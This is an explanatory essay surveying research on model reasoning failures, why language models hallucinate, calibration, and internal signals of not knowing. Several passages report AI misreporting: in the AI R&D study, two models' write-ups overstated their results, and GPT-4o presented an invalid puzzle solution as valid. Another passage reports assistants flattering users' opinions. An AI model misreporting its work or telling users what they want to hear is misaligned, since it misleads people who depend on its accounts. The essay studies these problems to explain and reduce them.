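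*A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) summarises the results of "The Illusion of Thinking" before criticising them. Ordinary models matched or beat reasoning-trained ones on easy puzzles, but the reasoning-trained models did clearly better on medium ones. On hard puzzles, every model's accuracy fell to zero. As the puzzles approached that difficulty, the reasoning-trained models began to write shorter traces, although they had plenty of tokens left. Models such as DeepSeek-R1 also failed the Tower of Hanoi at about the same number of disks even when the researchers told them exactly how to solve it.

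Khan and colleagues, who work at the drug company Pfizer, argue that the test measured something other than reasoning. They first object that solving the puzzle with 13 disks takes 8,191 moves at about 8 tokens each, or about 65,528 tokens, which exceeds the models' limit of 64,000. They also cite an earlier critic, Lawsen, who pointed out that some puzzles in the set had no solution.

Their second objection is that small errors add up. If a model gets each move right with probability p, it completes m moves without a mistake with probability p^m. Their own example is a model that is right 99.99% of the time, and the table also shows one that is right 99.9% of the time:

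| Disks | Moves | No mistakes at 99.9% per move | No mistakes at 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 1.7% | 66% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 0.03% | 44% |

A model that makes one mistake per thousand moves on average would therefore go from usually succeeding to almost never succeeding when the stack grows by only four or five disks. This apparent collapse requires no change in how the model works. Most people writing out 8,191 moves by hand would also make a mistake.

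These objections explain much of the collapse, but not why the traces got shorter while the models still had room to continue. The slips are also a real limitation. A short computer program makes the same moves without error, so a model that knows the rule but can't follow it for long is not executing it as a program would.

Khan and colleagues also tried letting models write and run code. Without code, OpenAI's o4-mini failed at the river puzzle and sometimes called solvable versions "logically impossible". With code, it solved a version with 20 pairs of people and a boat for four. Its first plan was wrong, but it tested the plan in a simulation, noticed the failure and switched to a method that worked. GPT-4o, which is not reasoning-trained, also started with a flawed plan, but it ran the plan and presented the invalid result as a solution. The comparison rests on a handful of conversations.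 It also doesn't show that o4-mini could have carried out the steps itself, because the computer did that. But it shows a model finding and correcting a mistake in its strategy, which is a large part of what people mean by reasoning.

Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results were "wrong" and came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. He said that models from GPT-5.5 on "do not suffer from this issue", but the article gives no scores for newer models on the puzzles. Better scores wouldn't settle the dispute, because Kambhampati would also expect them. He thinks new training lets a model handle longer problems without teaching it the underlying algorithm. Deciding between the two views would require testing whether a current model's error rate per move stays constant as puzzles grow far beyond anything in its training, or starts to rise at some length.

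### Where current models still fail

Current models are also inconsistent on much easier questions. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people but that at least one model had previously got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

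How serious this drop is depends on what causes the errors. A model with a 97% chance of being right on every question would get five tries in a row right 86% of the time, so random slips alone could produce a drop of this size. Failing a reworded version of a question the model has just answered correctly is more worrying, because it suggests that the answer depended on the wording. The 86% score reflects both random slips and failures on reworded questions.

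Most of the wrong answers (73%) came instead from errors in visual perception, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with errors on text. A model that misreads a picture can still reason well from the wrong information. Such errors are a serious weakness, but they are poor evidence that a model merely continues text with likely words.

Models' mistakes in mathematical writing fit the sceptics' account better. Idrissi (2026), who uses models heavily for research in pure mathematics, reports in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* that they sometimes introduce an extra assumption, or apply a theorem in a setting where it doesn't hold, and surround the mistake with pages of sensible mathematics. One would expect this from a system that reproduces the usual next step without checking that its conditions are met. Idrissi also finds that each paragraph can look reasonable while the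 text as a whole makes no progress, and has seen little evidence that models can build a theory over time.

Even a formal check may not catch such mistakes. OpenAI released a Lean proof with its result on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Torres cites a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that this Lean proof does not correspond to the written proof. A valid Lean proof establishes the theorem stated in Lean, but the written proof can still contain a bad argument.

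AI research is closer to the test Marcus wants, because it requires judgement about which ideas are worth trying. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5's achieved 2%.

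Two models that had prior knowledge of the human method did better, as the retrieval account predicts. But they were also newer, which may have helped, and they still didn't fully solve the task. Most human researchers would probably not have come up with the method either. The lack of a checkable answer can't explain the original failure, because the models could run experiments and measure how well each idea worked. The first two models' write-ups nevertheless overstated what they had achieved.

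## Why language models state falsehoods

Models also state falsehoods in tasks that need no research or judgement. In May 2025, Adam Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* explains such errors in two steps. Pretraining produces them even when every statement in the training text is true. Post-training fails to remove them because most tests of language models reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

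### From writing statements to judging them

Kalai and colleagues first compare writing valid statements with sorting statements into valid and false ones. Statisticians have studied sorting for decades and know a lot about when it must fail. Kalai and colleagues prove that if a base model writes few falsehoods, it can also be used to sort statements well. So if no method can sort a certain kind of statement, base models will write false statements of that kind.

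Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible false ones, and let |V| and |E| be their sizes. To sort with a base model, look up the probability it gives to a statement and label the statement valid if this is more than 1/|E|. Half of the test consists of valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the kind of text the model trains on. The other half consists of false statements, drawn evenly from E. Write err for the share of the model's own output that is false, and err_iiv for the share of the test it sorts wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). Then

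$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

The proof handles the two kinds of sorting mistake separately. The first is accepting a false statement. Each false statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model accepts it only if its probability of writing that statement is above 1/|E|, which is twice as large. Each such mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's rate of writing false statements as to its error rate on the test.

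The second is to reject valid statements because the model gives them too little probability. Suppose these statements make up 30% of the text, and therefore 15% of the test. If the model's probabilities match the text overall, statements below the threshold also make up 30% of its output. At most |V| of those statements are valid, and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones make up at most |V|/|E| of the output. If there are a hundred false statements for every valid one, that is at most 1%, so at least 29% of the output must be false.

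The last term, δ, is the gap between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of the text that does. Kalai and colleagues treat it as a weak form of miscalibration, and compare measuring it to checking whether a forecaster's average predicted chance of rain matches the share of days on which it rains.

Pretraining tends to make δ small. If statements above the threshold made up 70% of the text but only 60% of the model's output, raising all their probabilities by the same factor would lower the average training penalty, and training adjusts the model to reduce that penalty. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions are consistent with this. The base model was well calibrated, and reinforcement learning made it less so.

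### The birthday case

Suppose the model has never seen a particular person's birthday but always names a date. With no information, it gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the sorting rule rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half the test wrong. Since δ is zero here, the bound is 2 × ½ − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

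To find out how often this happens, we need to know how many people the model has never read about. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate this kind of quantity from the items that appear exactly once. Suppose a text mentions birthdays 100 times: 80 mentions are of celebrities who come up repeatedly, and 20 are of people who come up once, perhaps in an obituary. With so many people appearing only once, there are probably many more who don't appear at all. Turing's method estimates that about 20% of further mentions will be of someone new.

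A base model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, provided that people ask about the famous and the obscure in the same proportions as the text mentions them. The exact theorem subtracts corrections for chance, which lower the guaranteed minimum to about 18% with 100 million training examples and about 8% with a million. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can get its error rate down to roughly the share of one-off facts, so the estimate is close to the best such a model can do.

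The same reasoning explains why models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong. Training text mentions every capital many times, so almost none of these facts are one-offs. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the paper published in *Nature*, reports that experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirm the link between one-off facts and errors.

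But facts that appear only once in the training data can't explain every invention. Models are known for making up references to books and articles, yet most publications are mentioned in several places, such as the author's web page and other people's bibliographies. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes some errors to poor models rather than missing facts. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. It reads the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which hide most of the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning-trained model from the same company, spelled the word out in its reasoning trace and correctly counted one. An older type of model, which predicts each word from the two before it, can't distinguish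 "She lost it and was completely out of" from "He lost it and was completely out of", because both end in "out of". If it has to choose between "her mind" and "his mind", it will be wrong half the time.

The bound is also less informative outside cases like birthdays. A yes-or-no question has one valid answer and one false one, so |V|/|E| is 1 and the formula gives a minimum of zero or less. A separate theorem covers multiple choice. The bound also applies directly only to base models, while most people use assistants.

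### Why true training text is not enough

Developers could prevent some errors by removing every false statement from the training text, since models repeat common misconceptions they have read. But the bound on errors would still apply, because the proof already assumes that the text contains no falsehoods.

Adding admissions of ignorance to the training text doesn't solve the problem either, because the theorem allows for them. A base model learns to write "I don't know" about as often as the phrase appears in similar places in that text. Obituary writers know the date of birth and include it, so a model that imitates obituaries also includes a date, whether or not it has any basis for one.

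A model that answers "I don't know" to everything never states a falsehood. This is consistent with the bound because the model's δ is large. Suppose 10% of the statements in the text are "I don't know". That answer makes up 100% of the model's output but only 10% of the text, so δ is 0.9. When used as a sorting rule, the model rejects all the other valid statements, which make up 45% of the test. The bound is then 2 × 0.45 − |V|/|E| − 0.9, which is below zero, so it allows an error rate of zero.

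Such a model is truthful but very bad at predicting text, which is what pretraining rewards. So is a model that only repeats passages from an accurate training text word for word. Kalai and colleagues also describe a more useful program that never hallucinates. It answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know".

So for a base model, avoiding falsehoods conflicts with predicting text well. Post-training can resolve this conflict by making the model's predictions somewhat less accurate. Kalai and colleagues therefore argue that a well-behaved assistant should be badly calibrated in their sense, because it should say "I don't know" far more often than people do in writing.

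### The same process for true and false statements

Kalai and colleagues don't attribute invented facts to word-by-word writing, because their proof uses only the probability of a whole statement. But critics who call a model "autocomplete" because it imitates text are partly right about the cause. On Kalai and colleagues' account, a base model invents birthdays because it imitates writers who had information the model lacks.

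On this account, a model produces true and false answers by the same process, with no special step in which it stops recalling and starts inventing. After "Albert Einstein was born on", a good base model gives nearly all the probability to 14 March. If the name is obscure, it spreads the probability over many dates. Either way, the software draws a date by the same method, and the sentence reads equally well. About one in 365 of the guesses about obscure people will be right by chance.

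This fits half of the confabulation claim, that models fill gaps with plausible inventions. But the word "confabulation" can mislead if it suggests a malfunction that happens only when the answer is false.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Post-training should be able to teach a model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues blame its limited success on how tests are scored. Most give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. Even guessing someone's birthday at random earns an average of 1/365 of a point. This scoring rewards models for guessing, as it does students who bluff in an exam.

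The scores matter because developers use them to choose between model versions and training methods. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a fair answer with some factual errors gets 5 or 6, and one that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4. An admission of ignorance could easily get the lower score.

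Two OpenAI models show how this can affect a ranking. The *Nature* paper compares them on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, with and without an instruction that only right answers earn credit:

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, no instruction | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, no instruction | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
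| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without the instruction, o4-mini ranks first by accuracy, although it gives more than three times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. If each wrong answer subtracted a point, o4-mini would score −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini −5. When GPT-5-mini was told to guess, it almost never abstained. Its accuracy rose by about 6 percentage points and its error rate by 56, so abstaining had evidently been the better choice on most of the questions it had skipped.

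### A penalty for wrong answers

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is old. Several national exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, took off marks for wrong answers. To make guessing worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the examiner gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. A guess with a probability p of being right is then worth

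$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} \;=\; \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2, and the *Nature* version has the right figure.) A guess at 60% confidence is worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain.

| Threshold t | Penalty | Value of a guess at 60% | Value of a guess at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
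| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Kalai and colleagues add two suggestions, one of which is to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. How much a mistake matters depends on the situation, since a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model will score best under some scoring rules and a bold one under others. Stating it lets a single model, in principle, do best under all of them by guessing when the penalty is low and abstaining when it is high.

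The other suggestion is to change the tests that developers already compete on, instead of adding new ones for hallucination, because a model that does well on a test of honesty can still lose to other models on all the existing tests.

### Testing the new scoring

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models with stated penalties for wrong answers. They also tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which the model answers a question twice and abstains if it judges that the two answers disagree. The table gives the average score per question on SimpleQA. The first two columns use ordinary scoring, and the last two use a stated rule equivalent to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer.

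| Model | Ordinary | Ordinary, with check | Penalty | Penalty, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check raised every model's score under the penalty but lowered every score under ordinary scoring, so a developer who cared about the ordinary ranking would leave it out.

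Most of this benefit, though, comes from having a penalty rather than from stating it. When the researchers applied the same penalty without telling the models, the check still helped all four and raised GPT-5 from 0.05 to 0.28. Kalai and colleagues also report that the check helps when the stated penalty is zero, but there they used a different procedure, in which the model picks the better of its two answers and never abstains.

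Stating the penalty did change the models' behaviour. They abstained more as the penalty rose, and even without the check, GPT-5's score improved from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. This counts against one part of the confabulation claim, that a model doesn't know when it is inventing, because adjusting to the penalty requires some estimate of the chance of being right. But the estimates were poor. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering.

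The experiment changed only how the researchers scored finished models. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead trained a model with 4 billion parameters to abstain when its confidence was low. Its confidence then separated right from wrong answers about as well as leading models' confidence did, even though it was far less accurate on factual questions. Among several leading models, the more accurate ones were not reliably better at avoiding hallucination. Both findings support the idea that abstaining when unsure is a separate skill from answering correctly.

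Training a model to follow a stated threshold has proved harder. An early method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, put the threshold in the prompt and rewarded the model accordingly, but its inventors reported that the model didn't learn to behave differently at different thresholds. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) presents a newer method that does teach models to adjust, so the details of the training mattered as well as the incentive.

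### Doubts about the scoring explanation

Scoring plausibly makes hallucinations persist, but nobody has shown how much of the problem it causes. Measuring this would require training similar models under both kinds of scoring at the scale of a commercial assistant. Developers also don't have to aim for high rankings. GPT-5-mini abstained on most of SimpleQA although this lowered its accuracy score, so OpenAI had evidently given some priority to avoiding errors.

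Models are also under pressure from the people who rate their answers during training, as Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) note in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*. These raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, and Sharma and colleagues found that five assistants flattered their users' opinions. A model trained on such ratings could learn to state a falsehood because the user believes it, and penalizing wrong answers on a mathematics test would do little to prevent that.

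Kalai and colleagues acknowledge the further difficulty that users rarely say how sure they want a model to be. A model that handles stated penalties perfectly might still misjudge an ordinary question about a medicine, where nobody has said how bad a mistake would be. Right, wrong and "I don't know" are also crude categories for answers that hedge or leave out a doubtful detail.

### The claim that hallucination is inevitable

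Some researchers think no change in training or scoring can eliminate hallucination. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) prove that every language model a computer can run will hallucinate under some circumstances. Their proof uses the diagonal argument that Georg Cantor devised to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

List all the models in one column and all possible questions in a row, and fill in every model's answer to every question. Then define the "truth" so that it contradicts the first model on the first question, the second model on the second question, and so on:

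| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Truth | no | yes | no |

Every model on the list is now wrong at least once. If the questions allow more than two answers, every model can be made wrong infinitely often. To do this, we choose a right answer to the nth question that differs from the answers the first n models give. The first model is then wrong on every question, the second on every question from the second onwards, and so on. More training doesn't help, because the list can include each model at every stage of its training.

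The proof is sound, but it depends on a strict definition of hallucination. Xu and colleagues give each question exactly one correct output and count anything else as a hallucination, so "I don't know" counts as one just as an invented court case does. Kalai and colleagues reject the conclusion for this reason. In their summary for general readers, they write that hallucinations are not inevitable "because language models can abstain when uncertain". The program with a database and a calculator never states a falsehood, but it fails Xu and colleagues' test on every question outside its list.

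The theorem also doesn't show how often a model will be wrong. Xu and colleagues argue that the failures aren't negligible because there are infinitely many of them, but infinitely many questions can together come up very rarely. Suppose the first question on the list comes up half the time, the second a quarter of the time, the third an eighth, and so on. A model that is wrong on every question from the 21st onwards would make a mistake only about once in a million questions.

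Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove this point in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They first strengthen the negative result by constructing a single ground truth on which every possible model fails infinitely often. They then show that, whatever the ground truth is, enough correct training data can make the probability of a wrong answer arbitrarily small.

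Suzuki and colleagues' method is no more realistic than the diagonal argument they use it to answer. It memorises every question and answer in the training data and gives an empty reply to anything else, so it works only if the data cover nearly all the questions that anyone is likely to ask. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible strings of just 20 characters. They admit that the amount of data can be huge, but they only want to show that the diagonal argument can't be what causes hallucinations in practice. Their result is compatible with the birthday bound, because hardly any fact would appear only once in so much data.

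Xu and colleagues' definition of truth is also artificial, because they construct it to contradict the models. In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) use a more natural question, whether a given computer program will ever stop running. Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can answer this correctly for every program. If a language model were wrong about only finitely many programs, adding a list of corrections would produce the procedure Turing proved impossible. So the model must be wrong about infinitely many. But this result applies only to models that always answer yes or no, and a language model can also say that it can't tell.

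*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) argues from Xu and colleagues' theorem that a model can't rid itself of hallucination and so needs outside help, such as documents retrieved from a database. Retrieval does reduce errors, but the theorem isn't the reason. Its diagonal argument also applies to a model combined with a fixed database, because a computer can still run the combination.

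Mohsin and colleagues also argue, more practically, that a network of limited size can't store an unlimited number of unrelated facts, so it will lack some dates and names however long it trains. This limits what a model can know, but it leads to false statements only if the model answers questions about the facts it lacks.

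## Whether a model can tell that it does not know

DeepSeek-V3 made up three birthdays for Adam Kalai when prompted to answer only if it knew the date. This could be because a model has no access to its own ignorance, which is the confabulation claim. It could also be because the network carries a signal that it lacks the date, but the signal doesn't affect whether it answers. Or the model might be able to report its doubt when asked how sure it is, and still give a date when nobody asks. Carrying a signal, reporting it and acting on it are separate abilities, and a model can have one without the others.

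### Confidence and accuracy

The oldest test compares a model's confidence with how often it is right. A model is calibrated if about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right, about 60% of those it gives with 60% confidence, and so on. But a calibrated model may still be unable to tell its good answers from its bad ones. Suppose three models answer the same 100 questions, and each gets 45 of the 50 easier ones and 30 of the 50 harder ones right:

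| | Confidence on the easier 50 | Confidence on the harder 50 | Calibrated? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 60% | Yes | 0.70 |
| Model B | 75% | 75% | Yes | 0.50 |
| Model C | 99% | 95% | No | 0.70 |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Model B's confidence matches its average accuracy but doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. Model C is badly overconfident, but its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones as well as Model A's does. The last column matters more than the one before it for judging whether a model can tell that it doesn't know.

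*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested Anthropic base models with up to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the probabilities that the largest models gave to options matched how often options with those probabilities were right. This broke down when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", which even the largest model chose too rarely. A model that weighs the given options well can therefore still be bad at recognising that none of them is right.

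The researchers also had the models answer open questions and then judge whether their own answers were true. Answers that the largest models rated as more likely true than false were right far more often than their answers overall. But without worked examples in the prompt, the models' ratings mostly stayed close to 50%. The models judged short answers much better when they were also shown several of their other attempts at the same question.

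Finally, they trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. After training on trivia, the largest model's predictions had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions and 0.93 on arithmetic, but only 0.62 on school mathematics problems and 0.61 on a story-completion task.

### What post-training does to confidence

The best-known evidence that post-training makes calibration worse comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which found that GPT-4's base model was better calibrated than the finished assistant. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar problem in two small open models. Of the versions it compared, those trained on people's preferences between answers had the worst calibration, and further training improved their calibration.

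This damage may be shallower than it looks. Kadavath and colleagues also tested assistants trained with human feedback, which were badly calibrated, and found that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely restored calibration on three sets of questions. At that temperature, a 90% to 10% preference between two answers becomes 71% to 29%. With two options, the adjustment lowers the model's confidence on every question but keeps the questions in the same order, from most to least confident. If this is enough to restore calibration, the training exaggerated the model's confidence but preserved the difference between firm and doubtful answers, as in Model C. Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that this adjustment can't repair.

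These studies read confidence from the probabilities of tokens. Recent studies usually ask the model to state its confidence as a number, which tests what it can report. The results vary a lot. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of about 98% and was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated, though mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. When GPT-5.6 Sol had to tell real portraits from AI-generated ones, its average confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy (*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, 2026).

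Average confidence that matches accuracy doesn't prove much, because a model that always writes "98%" will look calibrated on any task where it happens to be right 98% of the time. The portrait study therefore also compared confidence on right and wrong answers. Confidence was almost the same on both for most of the models it tested in June 2026. For the leading models of July it differed by up to 12.4 points, so their confidence contained some information about which answers were wrong. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a narrow case study of how six leading models misjudged writers' ages, found that for five of them confidence either contained no such information or was higher on wrong answers, and that a high number mostly indicated which model had written it.

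Training a model to reason seems to help it tell when it does not know. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how closely models' stated confidence followed their actual chance of being right. The average correlation was 0.94 for five reasoning-trained models, including o3 and DeepSeek-R1, and 0.48 for the others. The others also gave a multiple of 5% in 91% of their reports, compared with 61% for the reasoning-trained models. Reasoning may help because a model that has tried two methods and got different results has the disagreement in its trace when it states its confidence.

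*ConfidenceBench* (2026), which put 200 questions to 15 models, also found that more reasoning effort generally improves calibration. Two of the models did better than the human tester. But the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better than older ones. So current models can report their uncertainty to some extent, but how well they do it depends on the model and the task.

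### Asking the same question ten times

There is a way to measure a model's uncertainty without relying on its reports. If a model has no information about a date, the random draw decides which date it writes, so repeated attempts should give different dates. The difficulty is that they will also differ in wording when the model is sure of the answer. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* deals with this by grouping answers by meaning. The researchers sample ten answers, and a second language model checks them in pairs. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other. If P(c) is the share of answers in group c, the semantic entropy is

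$$-\sum_c P(c)\,\ln P(c)$$

(The full version weights the answers by their probabilities, but simple counting works about as well.) The entropy is 0 if all the answers mean the same thing and rises as they scatter:

| Question | Ten answers, grouped by meaning | Semantic entropy | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which country's national music is fado? | 10 for Portugal | 0 | No |
| An obscure person's birthday | 4, 3, 2 and 1 for four dates | 1.28 | Yes |
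| Another obscure birthday | 10 different dates | 2.30 | Yes |
| Can people see the Great Wall of China from the Moon? | 10 for "yes" | 0 | No |

The fado question comes from the paper, and the other rows are invented. In the last row, the model has learned a popular misconception and repeats it every time, so its false answer gets the same score as the true one about Portugal, and no threshold can separate them. Semantic entropy therefore detects only arbitrary errors, the narrow class that the paper calls "confabulations".

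The grouping can also go wrong. The researchers asked Llama 2 when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and some answers were 1998 while others were 1 October 1998. The method put these in separate groups and wrongly flagged them as confabulations.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 for predicting mistakes. Measuring variation in exact wording scored 0.69. Showing the model its own attempts and asking it whether the main answer was true scored 0.70. The test also counted consistent errors, so semantic entropy would presumably score higher on arbitrary errors alone. In a separate test, GPT-4 wrote short biographies of 21 little-known people, and the researchers checked 150 of its claims. Sampling new answers about each claim detected false claims substantially better than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely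 to be true.

The paper concludes that models are better at knowing what they don't know than earlier work had suggested, but "they just don't know they know what they don't know". This goes a little too far, because an outside program calculates the spread of ten answers, and a roulette wheel also produces scattered numbers without knowing anything. Researchers have to look inside the network to find out whether it contains a signal that it doesn't know the answer.

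### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such a signal in two Gemma 2 models and in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then searched for internal features that were active almost only on known names or almost only on unknown ones.

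Some features in the models' middle layers distinguished known names from unknown ones, and the same features worked for all four kinds of name. One feature responded to known names such as Michael Jordan and *12 Angry Men*, and another to unknown ones such as "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The features for unknown names were also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

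To test whether these features affect behaviour, the researchers put 100 questions about unknown names to the assistant version of Gemma 2 2B, which declined to answer some of them. When they turned up the unknown-name feature, it declined nearly all of them, and it also declined a question about a well-known basketball player. When they altered the network so that it could no longer represent this feature, it declined far fewer. The model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but it invented an answer when the researchers turned up the known-name feature. They had found these features in the base model, so post-training had apparently taught the assistant to use a signal that pretraining had already created.

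The features also affect how the model looks up facts. Attention steps in later layers normally copy facts about a person from the name to the place where the answer will go. The unknown-name feature weakens this copying, even for a famous name. The researchers made very large changes, about twice the normal size of the network's whole internal vector at that point, and the effects were smaller in the two larger models.

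In 2025 Anthropic found a related mechanism in Claude. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* reports that Claude declined unfamiliar questions by default, and that features for known names switched this default off. Claude declined to answer a question about Michael Batkin, an invented person, but made up an answer when the researchers activated the features for a familiar name.

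This mechanism can fail without any interference, because recognising a name is different from knowing a particular fact about the person. Suppose the training text mentions a minor politician a few hundred times, always in reports of votes and speeches, and never gives a date of birth. When a user asks for the date, the name is familiar enough to activate the known-name features, which switch off the tendency to decline. The model then produces a date based only on which dates are plausible. It would have been more likely to decline if the name had been completely unknown.

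The network may still have some evidence of the problem before it answers. Ferrando and colleagues looked for features that could predict a mistake after the model had read the whole question but before it answered. The best predictor in an earlier Gemma model had an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, this feature responds to phrases about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation". The researchers excluded every question the model declined, so the model had answered even when this feature signaled a likely mistake.

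### How a model comes to answer anyway

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, investigated why this happens. They tested ten assistants with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. Their questions included answerable ones, ones with no definite answer, and ones whose answer was missing from the text provided.

Before a model writes its first token, it gives every possible token a raw score. Nguyen and colleagues took the highest score among tokens that would begin an answer and subtracted the highest score among tokens that would begin a phrase such as "I don't know". A positive margin favours answering. Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25 on one unanswerable question, so the top answering token was about 26 times as probable as the top declining one. The sign of the margin correctly predicted whether the models answered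 or declined in 97.6% of cases.

The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, with an average AUROC of 0.81, so the networks did detect the difference. But the margin was still positive, favouring an answer, on 11% to 41% of the unanswerable questions, depending on the model.

The researchers then looked for the parts of each network that control the margin. They made the strength of every attention head (a unit of an attention step) and every processing step adjustable, and found that typically about 5% of them mattered for separating the two kinds of question. The parts that promote answering tended to come in earlier layers than those that promote declining. When a model answered a question it should have declined, the later parts did push towards declining, but too weakly to cancel the effect of the earlier ones.

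Changing the strength of these parts shifted the models' behaviour:

| | Wrongly answers an unanswerable question | Wrongly declines an answerable question |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 30% | 32% |
| Declining parts made stronger | 20% | 42% |
| Answering parts made stronger | 42% | 21% |

Strengthening the declining parts thus made the models more cautious about everything, so it is a poor way to reduce hallucination. Multiplying the output of the answering parts by 10 nearly eliminated wrongful declining, but multiplying the output of the declining parts by 1,000 still left many wrongful answers.

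The labels "answering" and "declining" are a simplification, though. Removing the answering parts flipped 32% of decisions from declining to answering and only 3% the other way, the opposite of what should happen if those parts only promoted answering. The margin became much worse at separating the two kinds of question. These parts evidently also carry information about whether a question has an answer.

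Nguyen and colleagues got better results by training a small separate network on the contributions of these parts, taken before the model adds them together. The network's decisions about when to answer were right 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the model's own margin, and it wrongly declined only 13% of answerable questions. It also did better than the margin on two new sets of questions for all the models, including two larger ones with 27 and 35 billion parameters. The models therefore contained information about which questions to decline that they weren't fully using.

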